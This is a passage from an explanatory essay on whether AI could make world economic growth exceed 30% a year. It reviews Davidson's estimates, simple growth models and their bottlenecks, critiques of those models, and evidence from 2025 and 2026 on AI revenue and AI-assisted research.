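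Some people argue that the long trend points to 30% growth within a few decades, that only AI could plausibly cause it, and that advanced AI must therefore arrive within a few decades. This is circular, because the trend resumes on schedule only if AI, or something like it, is already doing what population growth used to do. The same reasoning would have failed over the past few decades, because the date the model gives for 30% growth kept getting later. Forecasts of AI have to be based on evidence about AI, and Davidson thinks the growth curve adds little beyond a reason to take a dramatic acceleration seriously.

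## Whether AI would make growth accelerate again

Christiano's third premise is that AI could replace what the demographic transition removed, by letting money buy thinking and labour directly. Open Philanthropy studied this question because one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated a roughly 80% chance that by 2100 AI would make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. Davidson examined whether economics gave good reason to dismiss that forecast. He defined explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year and estimated how likely it is by 2100.

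### Davidson's three arguments

Christiano's first argument is that AI would bring back the ideas feedback loop. He imagines robots that can do any human job for less than a person costs, so extra output would again lead to extra workers. If the loop sped up growth before the demographic transition, it should do so again.

Davidson also looked at models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. In these models, investment alone can't keep growth going, because machines need people to use them. If a country hands out more and more laptops, it eventually runs out of users. But if AI can do the user's job too, the economy can keep growing by building more laptops and more AI to use them. Most of the models then produce much faster growth, including some in which technology improves at a fixed rate however many researchers there are. This argument doesn't rely on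 the ancient data, so it would hold even if those data showed no acceleration.

The last argument is from ignorance. Economists disagree about why growth rose over ten thousand years and why it has been so steady in frontier economies since about 1900. Someone who trusts none of the explanations has no grounds for ruling out another rise in growth. That counts against assigning a probability near zero, but it doesn't help much in choosing a figure.

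Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10% in the main text, and gives a best guess of about 30% in an appendix. He starts with a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top remote worker can. He thinks such AI would have an 80% chance of causing explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way, and a 25% chance that something would. The chance of explosive growth is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, if the AI arrives, and 0.45 × 0.6, or 27%, overall. A small allowance for other causes brings the total close to 30%. He adds that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60%.

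Economists who forecast long-run growth are much more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, they expected income per person to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and none gave even a 10% chance that it would average more than 6%. But the survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century and didn't mention the possibility of advanced AI. The economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

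### A small model of AI workers

A small model shows what the feedback loop needs in order to speed up growth. It is only an illustration. Output Y comes from technology A, a stock K of AI workers and machines, and a quantity W of things that money can't increase, such as land:

Y = A·K^(1−α)·W^α

Here α is the share of production that depends on the fixed inputs. The economy spends a constant share of output on new AI workers, and a constant share of those workers do research. Technology improves as in the semi-endogenous model, where λ is the return to adding researchers and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

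Suppose the number of AI workers doubles. With the same technology, output rises by a factor of 2^(1−α), which is less than two because there is no more land than before. The workforce can keep growing at the same percentage rate only if technology improves by a factor of 2^α to make up the difference. Meanwhile, twice as many researchers can keep technology growing at its old rate until it is 2^(λ/β) times better. If that is more than the economy needs, growth accelerates. The condition is therefore

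λ/β > α

With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of the workforce supports a 26% improvement in technology. If α is 0.05, the economy needs an improvement of only 3.5%, so growth accelerates. If α is 0.4, it needs 32%, and growth slows down.

Davidson gets the same condition from Kremer's model. Using an estimate of how quickly American research has become harder, he finds that growth accelerates if land's share of production is below about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach the same threshold in terms of the inputs that money can expand, which must have a weight of at least 0.68 in production.

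Money also can't quickly increase the number of people, so partial automation may not be enough. In 2021 capital earned about 40% of income. In one of Davidson's models, where people still do part of the work, growth doesn't accelerate without limit until capital's share passes 75% in both production and research.

Automating research alone might not be enough either. If people still have to produce everything else, lasting acceleration requires β to be below 1, and for the American economy as a whole it is about 3. Davidson's main reply is that the AIs doing the research would also work out how to automate the rest of the economy. He adds that β is only about 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software, so the technologies that produce AI workers could improve at an accelerating rate even if most others didn't.

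Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee fast growth. The model eventually settles into hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of

B = (λ − αβ)/(1 + λ + β − αβ)

With λ = 1, β = 3 and α = 0.05, B is about 0.18. An economy on that path would take about 170 years to go from 3% growth to 30%, but 19 years if it started at 15%. The timing therefore depends heavily on how fast the AI workforce can grow at the beginning, which in turn depends on what an AI worker costs.

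Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how little an AI worker would have to cost for growth to exceed 30% a year, using a model in which technology doesn't improve. The cost must be less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power and the chip prices of the time. At that cost, the economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, growth that fast looks unlikely at those chip prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

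### Tasks that stay slow

The small model treats all work as interchangeable. But production consists of many tasks, and a slow one can limit total output. If machines make bread and cheese instantly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, the number of sandwiches made per hour depends on how fast that person works.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build this idea into a model of the whole economy. They conclude that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and people still earn about two thirds of all income. This happens because the goods that machines produce become so cheap that most spending goes to the few tasks that people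 still do.

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists, gives farming as an example. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But farming now accounts for only a couple of percent of American output, so even very large improvements in it barely affect total output. Computing has followed a similar course, which helps to explain why decades of rapid progress have not made the economy accelerate.

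This explains the past well, but it doesn't show that growth must stay slow. The result depends on machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Davidson points out that growth can keep accelerating, even though a few human tasks always remain, if that fraction rises from half one year to two thirds the next and three quarters the year after, and the machines themselves keep improving.

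A permanent bottleneck also takes time to bind, and output could rise enormously before it does. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much. Let f be the share of tasks that people still have to do, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI makes every other task almost free and people move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

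(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Output rises a hundredfold with f at 10% and σ at 0.5, but only eightfold with f at 25% and σ at one third. Whether either rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. To average 30% a year, the hundredfold rise would have to take about 18 years and the eightfold rise about eight.

They concede that the formula is generous because it assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. They also have little evidence about f, and the gains could come slowly. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years would average only about 12% a year.

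Benjamin Jones also objects that more machines don't always help. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. An AI physicist might need a new particle collider to test its theories, and would have to wait for people to build it. Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal without such inventions. Average output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume $1 million worth, so bringing everyone up to that level would multiply world output by 100. That reply is only partly convincing, because some of what rich people buy, such as a house in a particular place, can't be produced in greater numbers.

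Land and energy leave considerable room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and that energy use could grow roughly a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. They are also sceptical that regulation would hold growth back for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers took them abroad anyway.

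They think each objection is unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself, but that several together are a more serious obstacle. Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, which is close to Davidson's estimate of 60%. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low, but also think high confidence is unwarranted because nobody has tested the models in such conditions.

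### Knife edges and unprecedented jumps

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes both reports for relying on models that are extremely sensitive to their assumptions. In the simplest model, output is exactly proportional to capital, and growth is steady. Growth fades away if returns are slightly lower, and output accelerates towards infinity if they are slightly higher. On this view, explosive growth follows trivially from the value chosen for returns.

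The criticism is stronger against forecasts of permanently steady growth. Steady growth requires returns to have one exact value, whereas growth accelerates over a range of values. In the small model, with λ/β at one third, it accelerates for any α below one third. Davidson found that most models of permanently steady growth depend on a similar coincidence, with a parameter taking an exact value. The main exception is the semi-endogenous model, in which growth will slow as population growth does.

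The essay's better point concerns the estimate of about one third for λ/β, which comes from past American research. The Foundation for American Innovation expects this ratio to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If it fell below 0.05, growth would stop accelerating even in an economy where fixed inputs had a weight of only 5%. Past data can't settle whether the ratio will fall that far, because no economy has ever increased its research workforce so quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu can still rely on their calculation without technological progress, but then the cost of AI workers matters even more.

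The essay still predicts that AI will speed up growth, possibly dramatically. It cites Philippon's finding that productivity rises by constant amounts, and suggests that AI will increase the amount added each year. Percentage growth would jump and then gradually slow, as it did after earlier inventions such as electricity. A big enough jump could bring a few years of explosive growth, though the essay describes sustained growth of 30% a year as very hard to imagine.

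Benjamin Jones thinks history offers little support for a jump of that size. Davidson notes that growth has risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and asks whether it could rise tenfold again. Jones objects that this ratio depends on a very uncertain figure for early growth. If early growth was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, but nobody would take that as evidence that 300% growth is coming. In percentage points, the increase is about three whichever early figure is right.

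He also notes that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 700 times richer. Growth over all of human history has raised American incomes to about 100 times the level needed to avoid starvation.

Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have made the same argument. Growth had never risen by more than about 0.3 percentage points by then, so a rise of three points would have seemed absurd. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks 30% growth is impossible, but it relies on a single precedent, and the case for 30% has to come from what AI can do.

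### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

The first link in the loop, from money to AI workers, can now be observed. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which can run more AI.

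The rising rate is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

OpenAI is also using AI to speed up its own research, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. It is harder to tell how much faster the research goes. In May, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research, so the survey's weakness doesn't show that the effect is small.

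The second link, from AI workers to better technology, is therefore less certain than the first. AI research also has bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how work other than coding limits the benefit of faster coding. If researchers spent half their time on other work before coding got faster, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work, even instant coding can only double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

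The last link, from better technology to faster growth in total output, is not yet visible. Forecasts put world growth lower in 2026 than in 2025. War and expensive oil explain part of the fall, so a small benefit from AI is still possible, but the forecasts are too low for a large acceleration this year.

Earlier statistics also gave little sign of an acceleration. Davidson discusses seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data up to 2014, looking for patterns that should appear before information technology causes explosive growth. Five were negative, and the other two pointed to explosive growth around 2100. Davidson took this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but thought that signs of it might appear in machine learning before they appeared in the economy as a whole. AI revenue has since grown far faster than 30% a year, although many small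 industries do that for a while without changing world economic growth.

Progress in AI research since 2021 makes Davidson's 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080 look too low. Raising it to 90% and keeping his other figures would put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 54%. His 60% chance that such AI would cause explosive growth is harder to update, because it depends mostly on bottlenecks outside AI companies. One of those bottlenecks may be political. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.
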